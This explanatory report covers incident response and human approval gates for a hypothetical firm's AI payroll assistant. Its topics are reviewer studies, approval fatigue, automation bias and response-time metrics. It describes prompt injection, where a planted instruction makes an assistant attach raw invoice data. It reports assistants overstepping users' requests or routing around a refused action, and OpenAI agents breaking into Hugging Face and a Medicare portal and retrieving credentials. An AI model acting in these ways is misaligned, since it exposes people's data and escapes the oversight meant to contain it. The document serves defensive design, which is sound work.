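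Requiring a second approver also reduces the number of unsafe emails sent, but it increases the number of necessary shutdowns refused. If two people each independently approve a third of unsafe emails, both will approve only about 11%. But if each independently dismisses 10% of real leaks, requiring both to agree to a shutdown raises wrong refusals from 10% to 19%. Two approvers aren't independent if one sees the other's answer, so Tarn should collect the answers separately.

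An approver should also have options beyond yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let people edit an action before approving it, so an account manager could remove the salary column from a spreadsheet. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, an assistant that is refused permission to email a file might create a public link to it instead.

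### What the approver needs to see

Hossain and colleagues tested how the evidence affects decisions. In their example, which resembles Priya's request, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a planted instruction makes the assistant copy the raw invoice rows into the attachment. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, so nothing in the final step shows that sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

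They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
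| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers who saw more evidence gave fewer unsafe approvals but took longer. The summary's benefit is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

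Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The summary didn't help when the danger depended on several earlier steps; both groups approved 7 out of 30 such requests. Unsafe requests were also much more common in the test than they would be at Tarn, where people would have less reason to expect one.

The evidence has to come from logs because a hijacked assistant can write a convincing explanation of what it is about to do. Hossain and colleagues therefore build the summary from recorded events, never from the assistant's account. In Anthropic's design, the automatic checker likewise sees the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's prose.

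### Who may take the assistant offline

Tarn should decide in advance who can approve a shutdown. CoSAI provides an example of a responsibility matrix, which assigns each person one of four roles. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for the decision. Of the other two roles, one is for people who give advice before the decision, and the other is for people who are told about it.

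| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |

The incident commander decides whether to order a shutdown, a lawyer advises, and an engineer carries it out. This way, the engineer who knows how to do it doesn't also have to weigh the harm to 240 clients.

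The matrix lists the lawyer as "consulted," which leaves open whether the shutdown waits if the lawyer is asleep. If it can't go ahead until the lawyer replies, the lawyer effectively has a veto. Tarn could instead give the lawyer ten minutes to respond and then let the commander decide without advice.

CoSAI advises organisations to adapt the matrix, and Tarn would need to. Tarn should add someone from payroll operations, who would know if a pay run is about to start. Its engineer would also disconnect the assistant from the outside provider's model rather than switch off the model, and should know how to do this without waiting for the provider.

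### How often people approve

The case for approval gates assumes that a person will notice a dangerous action and refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the assistant's permission requests, up from an earlier published figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 3% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%.

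To test whether people would refuse a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers stopped just six that the checker would have let through, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

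The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making automatic checking the default. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the assistant had overstepped, the checker missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

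Other researchers have found similar but less extreme results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. When people had to approve every action, they blocked 59.6% of these seven. They allowed an unrequested call to an airport 88% of the time, but let the assistant read private messages only 35% of the time. People do refuse when they can see what is at stake, but a 35% leak rate would be far too high for salary files.

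### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is like alert fatigue, but it comes from answering too many approval requests. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who saw more requests may have differed in other ways.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 real reviewers who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code changes, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

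The AI-written code may have improved, which would make approving more of it sensible. Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly and don't claim to have shown the cause. They think the drop in comments suggests habit, since reviewers with good reason to trust the code more could still have inspected it as closely as before. But reviewers could also reasonably spend less effort checking a source that is rarely wrong.

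Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably understate their own carelessness. Encouragingly, 76.6% said they check more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

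Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of assistants mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the software to approve everything. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it may allow any code inside the script to run.

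A 5% refusal rate is slightly below the 5.4% needed to justify a half-hour wait at Tarn's shutdown gate. An incident commander who sees one shutdown request a year won't have fatigue from repeated requests, but none of these studies tested such a person.

### Following wrong advice

When responders decide whether to approve a high-risk action, their evidence may include a language model's judgement that the leak is real. Over-reliance on automated advice is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. An incident commander might shut down the assistant because a model's summary wrongly reported a leak, or leave it running because the summary omitted a second leak.

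Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters simulated the system and made its first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. Reviewers could come to trust a real triage model in the same way before its first serious mistake.

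*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but one trial suggests that awareness alone won't be enough. NEJM Clinician reports that the trial involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who could consult suggestions without them.

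Some evidence also suggests that professionals do better than most experiments imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the others paid members of the public to do tasks in which they had no stake. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than members of the public, after adjustment for factors such as age and trust in AI. Motivation and training probably reduce automation bias, but the radiologists' results suggest that expertise does not eliminate it.

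People can also trust advice too little. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that in security tasks, some participants gave up a correct answer for a confident wrong one, while others ignored correct advice because it sounded unsure. A survey reported in SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* found that 65% of security professionals spend more time deciding when to trust AI recommendations. When responders must approve an action, that time adds to *t*.

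A commander's feeling of having looked carefully is weak evidence that a decision is right, because the checks may have missed what mattered. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising AI agents ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

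Tarn can make independent judgement easier. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The commander could read the raw alerts and write down a provisional answer before opening the model's summary. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction took extra work.

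### Fewer gates

If people stop paying attention after dozens of requests, Tarn should send them fewer. To decide when the assistant needs approval, Tarn can compare what a review saves with what it costs. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause a leak, and reviewers stop 45% of unsafe requests and wrongly refuse 8% of harmless ones, as with the plainest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' test. Each review then saves an average of £9 if a leak costs £20,000, but only 9 pence if it costs £200. If each wrong refusal costs £10, a review costs about 80 pence plus the reviewer's time, so requiring approval is worthwhile only where a leak would cost £20,000.

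The 9-pence gate also uses up attention that reviewers need for the £9 gate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a process in which software first blocks actions that nobody should approve, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the remainder to a person. At Tarn, the software could always block emails that send salary files to unknown domains and always allow drafts.

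Who writes these rules makes a difference. In Yan's study, another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who were asked about every action. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan had to recruit extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

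The result is a reason not to ask users to write the rules and then leave most decisions to them, but it doesn't show that firm rules fail. Tarn's security team could set firm rules, and the software could enforce them without asking Priya. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic gate that blocked an action if it broke the user's instruction or if the evidence was incomplete. With one assistant, the gate cut the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the assistant completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

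A rule that checks only single actions will miss attacks that build up over several permitted steps. Tarn can remove most gates on reading and drafting, but the gate on sending has to depend on where the file's contents came from.

### Reversible first steps

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution, which leave room to correct a mistake. Tarn could hold every email to an outside address for ten minutes before sending it, or use sharing links that it can cancel. Cancelling a link works only until someone downloads the file, so these measures help most when another check runs during the delay.

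Responders can reduce the expected loss from waiting for approval by first taking a small, reversible step. Suppose Tarn can switch off the assistant's outside traffic, which would stop 90% of the loss and cost £1,500 if the alert were false. Doing so at once saves an expected 0.3 × 9,000 × 0.5 = £1,350, against an expected cost of 0.7 × 1,500 = £1,050, so it is worth doing without approval. If the leak is real, the remaining loss is £1,000 an hour, so the expected cost of waiting half an hour for a decision on the full shutdown falls from £1,500 to £150.

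This also takes pressure off the commander, who can spend the half hour finding out whether the leak is real. The small step still needs a time limit, because if nobody reviews it, a false alarm may leave Tarn's clients with a partly working assistant for days.

### Sampled review

Tarn can let low-risk actions run and check a random sample afterwards. If software allows 480 outside requests a day and staff examine 25 of them, each has about a 5% chance of review. Staff would have an even chance of discovering a fault that leaks one record a day within about 13 days. That delay may be acceptable for minor details but not for a client's whole payroll, so sampling can't replace human approval before serious, irreversible actions.

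Sampling can also be used to test the approvers. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. Tarn could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a request that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved. If account managers approve 8 out of 20 such requests, the gate is stopping about 60% of them, and Tarn can use that figure in its calculations instead of assuming that reviewers are always right.

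## What time to acknowledge and time to resolve measure

Waiting for approval adds minutes to a response. Tarn has to record when each step happened to measure that delay and compare it with the others. CoSAI asks for such a timeline in the review after an incident. Most security teams also summarize their timelines with two averages, the mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) and the mean time to resolve (MTTR).

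### One leak from start to closure

Suppose a software change makes the assistant reuse stored answers across tenants, so clerks at Corbel see salaries from Dunmore, another of Tarn's clients.

| Moment | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mon 09:00 | A clerk at Corbel sees Dunmore's salaries |
| First log entry | Mon 09:10 | Software writes the latest replies to the log |
| Alert | Mon 11:00 | A reply contains one of Dunmore's canary records |
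| Acknowledgement | Mon 11:04 | An analyst takes on the alert |
| Approval asked | Mon 11:20 | The analyst has confirmed the leak and requests a shutdown |
| Approval given | Mon 11:35 | The incident commander agrees |
| Containment | Mon 11:40 | An engineer shuts the assistant down |
| Recovery | Mon 17:00 | The assistant returns without its cache |
| Resolution | Tue 15:00 | Engineers finish repairing and testing the cache |
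| Closure | Fri 11:00 | Analysts have searched the old logs and close the case |

Each of the usual measures is the interval between two of these moments:

| Measure | From | To | This leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Start | Alert | 2 hours |
| Time to acknowledge | Alert | Acknowledgement | 4 minutes |
| Time to contain | Alert | Containment | 40 minutes |
| Exposure time | Start | Containment | 2 hours 40 minutes |
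| Time to resolve | Alert | Closure | 96 hours |

To get MTTA or MTTR, Tarn adds up the relevant interval for every alert or case in a period and divides by their number.

Exposure time is the time to detect plus the time to contain. In this incident, acknowledgement took 4 of the 160 minutes and approval took 15. An analyst who acknowledged the alert twice as fast would have shortened the exposure by 2 minutes. A rule that detected the first wrong reply as soon as it reached the log would have shortened it by 110 minutes.

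Investigators often find such early log entries after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The start of an incident is usually the hardest moment to pinpoint. *Incident response metrics*, a guide from Rootly, which sells incident-management software, advises teams to work it out from logs during the review. If they use the time someone declared the incident instead, the harm will seem shorter than it was. Sometimes the logs don't show when an incident started, and Copilot's customers never learnt when the fault with labelled emails began.

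### What the R stands for

Teams use "MTTR" for several different intervals. If Tarn's engineers began the repair at noon on Monday, the same leak gives all of these results:

| Meaning of the R | From | To | This leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | Alert | A responder starts work | 4 minutes |
| Recover | Start | Users have the service back | 8 hours |
| Repair | Repair work begins | Engineers have tested the repair | 27 hours |
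| Remediate | Detection | The threat is gone and systems work again | 28 hours |
| Resolve, counted from the harm | Start | Engineers have fixed the cause | 30 hours |
| Resolve, counted from the alert | Alert | Closure | 96 hours |

In security, "respond" can also mean the 28-hour interval. Definitions of the other times vary too. Some teams measure the time to contain from the first intrusion, which would make it 160 minutes here instead of 40. Two companies can therefore compare their averages only if they start and end each measurement at the same events.

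Rootly recommends counting from the start of the harm to the repair, which has the advantage of including the time before anyone noticed. Tarn counts from the alert to the closure because its software records both moments, so nobody has to estimate them. But 68 of the 96 hours came after the repair, while analysts searched old logs for other mismatches. Skipping that search would cut Tarn's MTTR sharply but leave its clients worse off. Tarn therefore needs to report exposure time as well, even when it can only estimate when the harm started.

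### Mean and median

Suppose Tarn's analysts acknowledge five alerts after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 186 minutes. The mean is 200 ÷ 5 = 40 minutes, although no alert waited close to 40 minutes. The median, or middle value, is 4 minutes. If the last alert had waited ten hours, the mean would have been about 123 minutes, but the median would still have been 4.

The median can hide the untypical incidents that may do most of the damage in data leaks, although Rootly calls it more honest because it describes a typical incident. If waiting costs £10,000 an hour, the five waits cost about £33,000, and the longest accounts for £31,000 of that. A team could report a median of four minutes every month even if nobody answers alerts at night.

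It helps to publish both figures and the number of alerts that waited longer than a set limit, such as 30 minutes. Rootly also suggests the 90th percentile, the time within which a team handled 90% of its incidents. With only five alerts, that is the time for the slowest one. Serious incidents are rarer and take longer than minor ones, so Rootly recommends calculating the figures separately for each severity level. Otherwise, the average changes whenever the mix of incidents does.

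### How grouping changes the averages

Now suppose the scanner reports one harmless string 90 times in a month. The analysts recognise it and acknowledge each alert within a minute. Ten alerts about real leaks wait 60 minutes each. The mean is

(90 × 1 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 6.9 minutes

Tarn then merges the 90 duplicates into one alert, and the mean for the same month becomes

(1 × 1 + 10 × 60) / 11 = 54.6 minutes

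The mean rose even though nobody became slower, because the first mean is the average wait per notification and the second is the average wait per distinct finding. Using the median doesn't avoid this problem, since it rises from 1 minute to 60. If Tarn keeps the raw alerts, it can recalculate the figures for earlier months whenever it changes how it groups alerts.

Grouping alerts into cases can also hide waits. In the invoice attack, an analyst might acknowledge the case at 10:50 on Monday, and the alert about the stolen token's use might join it at 02:15 on Tuesday. Subtracting the alert's time from the acknowledgement's gives minus 15 hours and 25 minutes. If software records this as zero, the alert appears to have been acknowledged instantly, although all the analysts were asleep when it arrived. Tarn should start timing a new wait whenever an alert adds a new secret, destination or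 tenant to an existing case.

A worse investigation can even have a lower MTTR. If analysts investigate the six alerts from that attack separately and close each after 15 minutes, MTTR is 15 minutes, but nobody finds the invoices. If they treat the alerts as one case and spend 20 hours tracing the invoices, MTTR is 20 hours.

Rootly advises leaving false alarms out of mean time to resolve (MTTR). This makes sense for counting outages, but the average then depends on which cases analysts decide are false alarms. Suppose nine real cases take 10 hours each and a tenth case takes 110 hours, so the mean is 20 hours. If an analyst wrongly dismisses the tenth case as a false alarm, the mean falls to 10 hours.

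### Acknowledgement without a responder

Rootly's software lets a person or an automated workflow set the time of acknowledgement. If Tarn's software acknowledged every alert after one second and then emailed an analyst, its MTTA would be one second whatever the analyst did next. People can also keep MTTA low without starting work, for example by tapping "acknowledge" at 03:00 and going back to sleep. Rootly warns that MTTA targets for individuals mostly lead people to acknowledge quickly and start work later.

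Tarn can count only acknowledgements by people, and compare the time of each with that of the first logged action on the case, such as a search or a revoked key. If someone acknowledged an alert after two minutes but ran the first search after 50, the real wait was 50 minutes. Measuring from the page can also hide a delay. If an alert sits in a queue for 20 minutes before the software pages anyone, those 20 minutes are left out.

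A language model that triages alerts may begin a real investigation within seconds, so it would be wrong to ignore its work altogether. Tarn could record both when the model starts and when a person takes over. A 20-minute wait for a person may do little harm if a playbook revoked the leaked key after 40 seconds, but it prolongs the leak if the next step needs human approval.

### Reopened and unfinished cases

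Suppose the cache fault returns a week after the first alert. Tarn reopens the case on the second Monday at 11:00 and closes it again at 13:00. Tarn could report the time to resolve as 170 hours from the first alert to the last closure, 98 hours during which the case was open, or 2 hours for the second stretch alone. Rootly's software overwrites the start time when someone reopens an incident, so subtracting the start time from the closing time gives 2 hours. The failed repair therefore shortens the recorded time from 96 hours to 2. The original times remain in the incident's timeline, and Rootly advises teams to use those and to track the share of cases that reopen.

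Tarn can't include the final durations of cases still open at the end of the month, but leaving those cases out biases the median towards quick ones. Suppose three of March's cases closed after 4, 10 and 30 hours, and two more are still open at midnight on 31 March, 6 and 20 hours after their alerts. The median of the closed cases is 10 hours, but one of the open cases has already lasted 20 hours.

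Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each unfinished case for as long as anyone has followed it:

| Hours after the alert | Cases followed this long | Cases closed at this point | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 53% × 0 = 0% |

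Only three cases count at 10 hours because one has closed and another has been open for only 6 hours. The share still open first drops below half at 30 hours, so the estimated median is 30 hours instead of 10. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works the same way with 500. The method assumes that cases were unfinished because of the date, not because they were difficult. If Tarn stopped tracking its hardest cases, the estimate would be too low.

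Counting cases in the month they close can also make a team look slower when it clears old cases. If Tarn closes 50 new cases after 10 hours each and five that have been open for 60 days, its MTTR for the month is 140 hours. If it had left the five old cases open, its MTTR would have been 10 hours.

### Waiting for a vendor

Tarn can't repair another company's product. Microsoft took about three months to close Copilot's path through Bing, and a customer that kept a case open for 90 days would have added 2,160 hours to its total resolution time. If its other 99 cases had taken 10 hours each, that one case would have raised its mean time to resolve (MTTR) from 10 hours to 31.5.

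Tarn could pause the clock while a case waits for the vendor if it wants to measure its own analysts' work. But the exposure clock has to keep running until Tarn switches off the faulty feature or the vendor repairs it. Otherwise, a paused case can look harmless while data is still leaking. Tarn could separately record how long it took to tell the vendor, how long the vendor took to repair the fault, and how long Tarn took to test the repair.

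### When the data is already gone

Revoking a leaked key ends the exposure time but doesn't recover the data already stolen. Suppose the key opens a store of 60,000 payslips, and a thief downloads 500 a minute. Revoking the key after ten minutes would make the exposure time look excellent, but the thief would still have 5,000 payslips. After two hours the thief would have all of them, so revoking the key after two days instead of two hours would make the exposure time 24 times as long without increasing the number stolen.

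Tarn should therefore report the number of affected records alongside exposure time. It also can't use exposure time to decide when to close the case, since no action will remove the thief's copies. A workable rule is to close the case once analysts have established which payslips the thief took and Tarn has notified the people or clients concerned.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running for internal training and evaluation broke into an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), its task was to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent wasn't serving users as an assistant does, and it took data from somebody else's system. But the case has unusually complete timestamps, because in November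 a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct what happened:

| Time in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the break-in after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
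| 11 September, 2:12pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September, 6pm | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | A minister's team informs the prime minister's office | 92 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June. Both dates are right, because 4am on 19 June in eastern Australia was 6pm on 18 June in UTC, the international reference time. Rootly recommends storing timestamps in UTC to avoid such confusion. In an account that IT-Online reproduces at length, OpenAI says its review found the activity in mid-August, close to the date in the documents.

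Services Australia's alert was an email from OpenAI. The agency took 35.5 hours to acknowledge it and 5 days and 15 hours to contain the problem. Those times are slow for a security team, but they cover only about 6% of the period between the break-in and the portal's shutdown, because the agency had no alert during the other 94%.

OpenAI could have shortened two delays in that period. It took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, then another 29 to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the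 breach might never have come to light without the email. In that case it would not have affected the agency's MTTA or MTTR, because both averages exclude leaks that nobody notices.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept its access, so it may have had access only briefly. But other intruders could have used the same weakness until 15 September. An organisation in this position should record both how long the known intruder had access and how long the weakness remained, because here the first could be an hour and the second was at least 88 days.

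Taking the portal offline contained the problem but did not fix it. The agency formed a team to fix the code, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister asked for the data to move to a newer government site. The known facts also changed. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, and a ministerial briefing on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI published a public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to the version that IT-Online reproduces, the agent had retrieved credentials. If the agency had closed its case on the day of the briefing, it would have had to reopen it.

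OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. Kwon told the inquiry that real-time alarms had enabled the company to alert the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If the company's claims are accurate, the improvement comes from faster detection and notification, neither of which the victim's MTTA would measure.

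### When legal clocks start

Data breach laws also set time limits, but these usually start when an organisation learns of the breach. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, the organisation that decides how to use the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, an organisation becomes "aware" when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After an alert or a tip-off, it may investigate briefly to establish whether that has happened, and the 72 hours don't run during this time. But the regulators also expect organisations to detect breaches and investigate promptly, so an organisation can't put off the deadline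 by leaving alerts unread.

In the Monday leak, Dunmore decides how to use its employees' data and Tarn processes it on Dunmore's behalf. Tarn must therefore tell Dunmore about the leak without undue delay, and the regulators treat Dunmore as aware once Tarn has told it. If Tarn tells Dunmore at 15:00 on Monday and Dunmore is in the EU, Dunmore has until 15:00 on Thursday to report the leak. Tarn closes its case on Friday at 11:00, 20 hours after that deadline. Dunmore can report what it knows by Thursday and add the rest later, but only if Tarn doesn't wait until it closes the case to share the facts. Tarn should record when it confirmed the leak and when it told each client, since MTTA and MTTR don't include either time.

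A long gap between a leak and its notification doesn't by itself prove a missed notification deadline. *Incident 1228* in the AI Incident Database describes a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority who reportedly uploaded the personal and health information of up to 3,000 people to ChatGPT in March 2025. According to the same entry, the authority notified the state's privacy commissioner on 6 October, 205 days after the last upload. Under a rule like the GDPR's, whether that was late would depend on when the authority became reasonably certain of the breach.

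The EU may lengthen the period for notifying regulators. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* explains that the package would raise the threshold for notifying regulators to the one that already applies to notifying the people affected. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the Council's text would require a report only if a breach is likely to pose a high risk to people, and would allow 96 hours to submit it. Under that text, Dunmore would have until Friday at 15:00.

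In late October 2026, this proposal was not yet law, so the 72-hour limit still applied. Negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only after its members had agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The EU had adopted the package's AI rules separately on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

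Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation that only suspects a serious breach of personal information must take reasonable steps to assess it within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach happened, it must notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable, with no 72-hour limit. The Act covers only personal information. The briefing on the Medicare portal found no evidence that the agent had accessed any, and stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

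Australia plans to make AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*), and the government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The effect of a reporting deadline will depend largely on when the reporting period starts. A deadline of a few days, counted from when a company becomes aware of a hack, could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI took to send its email, but none of the 54 days before its review found the break-in.

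## Whether faster response times show improvement

Suppose Tarn's mean time to resolve (MTTR) falls from 30 hours in the spring quarter to 24 hours in the summer quarter, and its directors conclude that the security programme has improved. Their conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Tarn recorded the times in the same way in both quarters.
2. The mix of cases stayed the same.
3. The fall is larger than chance would usually produce.
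4. Shorter cases do less harm.
5. Tarn did not overlook more leaks than before.

If any of these is false, MTTR can fall while the programme stays the same or gets worse.

### Records and the mix of cases

Changes in record-keeping can easily lower MTTR by six hours. In the summer, Tarn might have started pausing the clock while a vendor repaired a fault, or overwriting the start time of reopened cases. Even under fixed rules, someone has to judge when a leak started and ended. *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, by Courtney Nash, describes incident durations as "fuzzy on both ends". Nash runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which holds more than 10,000 public reports on software failures.

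Tarn can deal with most of this by keeping the raw timestamps and recalculating both quarters under one written definition. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* shows how precise a definition may need to be. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, counts an incident as internally detected only if an automatic alert led to it, not if someone linked an alert to it afterwards.

The start date of a leak is a judgement, so it is harder to recalculate than a timestamp. Tarn could ask a colleague to re-date the start of ten leaks from each quarter, without telling the colleague which quarter each leak came from. If the new dates are consistently earlier than the originals for one quarter but not the other, the analysts have changed how they date the start of leaks.

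The mix of cases can also change MTTR. In an example from Rootly, four of a month's five incidents take less than 45 minutes, but one severe incident raises the mean to 81 minutes. If no severe incident happens the next month, the mean falls by more than half, even if the team responds as before.

MTTR can even fall when every kind of case takes longer. Tarn's figures could look like this:

| Kind of leak | Spring cases | Spring mean | Summer cases | Summer mean |
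|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 12 | 10 hours | 15 | 12 hours |
| Complex | 6 | 70 hours | 3 | 84 hours |
| All | 18 | 30 hours | 18 | 24 hours |

Both kinds of leak took 20% longer to resolve in the summer, but MTTR fell by 20% because there were fewer complex leaks. To correct for this, Tarn can apply the summer times to the spring mix:

(12 × 12 + 6 × 84) / 18 = 36 hours

The corrected figure is 20% higher than in the spring, not 20% lower. The correction accounts only for differences that Tarn has recorded. Because there were only three complex cases in the summer, one unusual case could change the result.

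### Whether chance could explain the fall

*Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), by Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič, examines how reliably MTTR shows a real improvement. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Davidovič used incident data from three companies, where most incidents were short and a few were very long. He repeatedly simulated two groups of incidents, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, as if a company had bought a product that always had that effect, and compared the groups' mean durations.

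Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the number of incidents at each company, and FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results:

| Company | Incidents in 2019 | MTTR got worse | MTTR fell by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% of simulations | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

At the first two companies, a product that shortened every incident would have appeared to make things worse about four times in ten. Davidovič concluded that MTTR and similar statistics are poorly suited to making decisions or analysing trends in incidents like these.

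In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff asked how many incidents a company would need to detect an improvement. The analysis assumes that durations are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Benninghoff set the curve's mean to 4.25 and its standard deviation to 1.25 to resemble Company B. With these values, the median incident lasts 70 minutes, and one in 20 lasts more than nine hours.

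These durations vary so much that a 10% cut is hard to detect. Their mean is about 153 minutes, so a 10% cut lowers it by about 15 minutes. With 100 incidents in each group, the difference between the two sample means has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 40 minutes.

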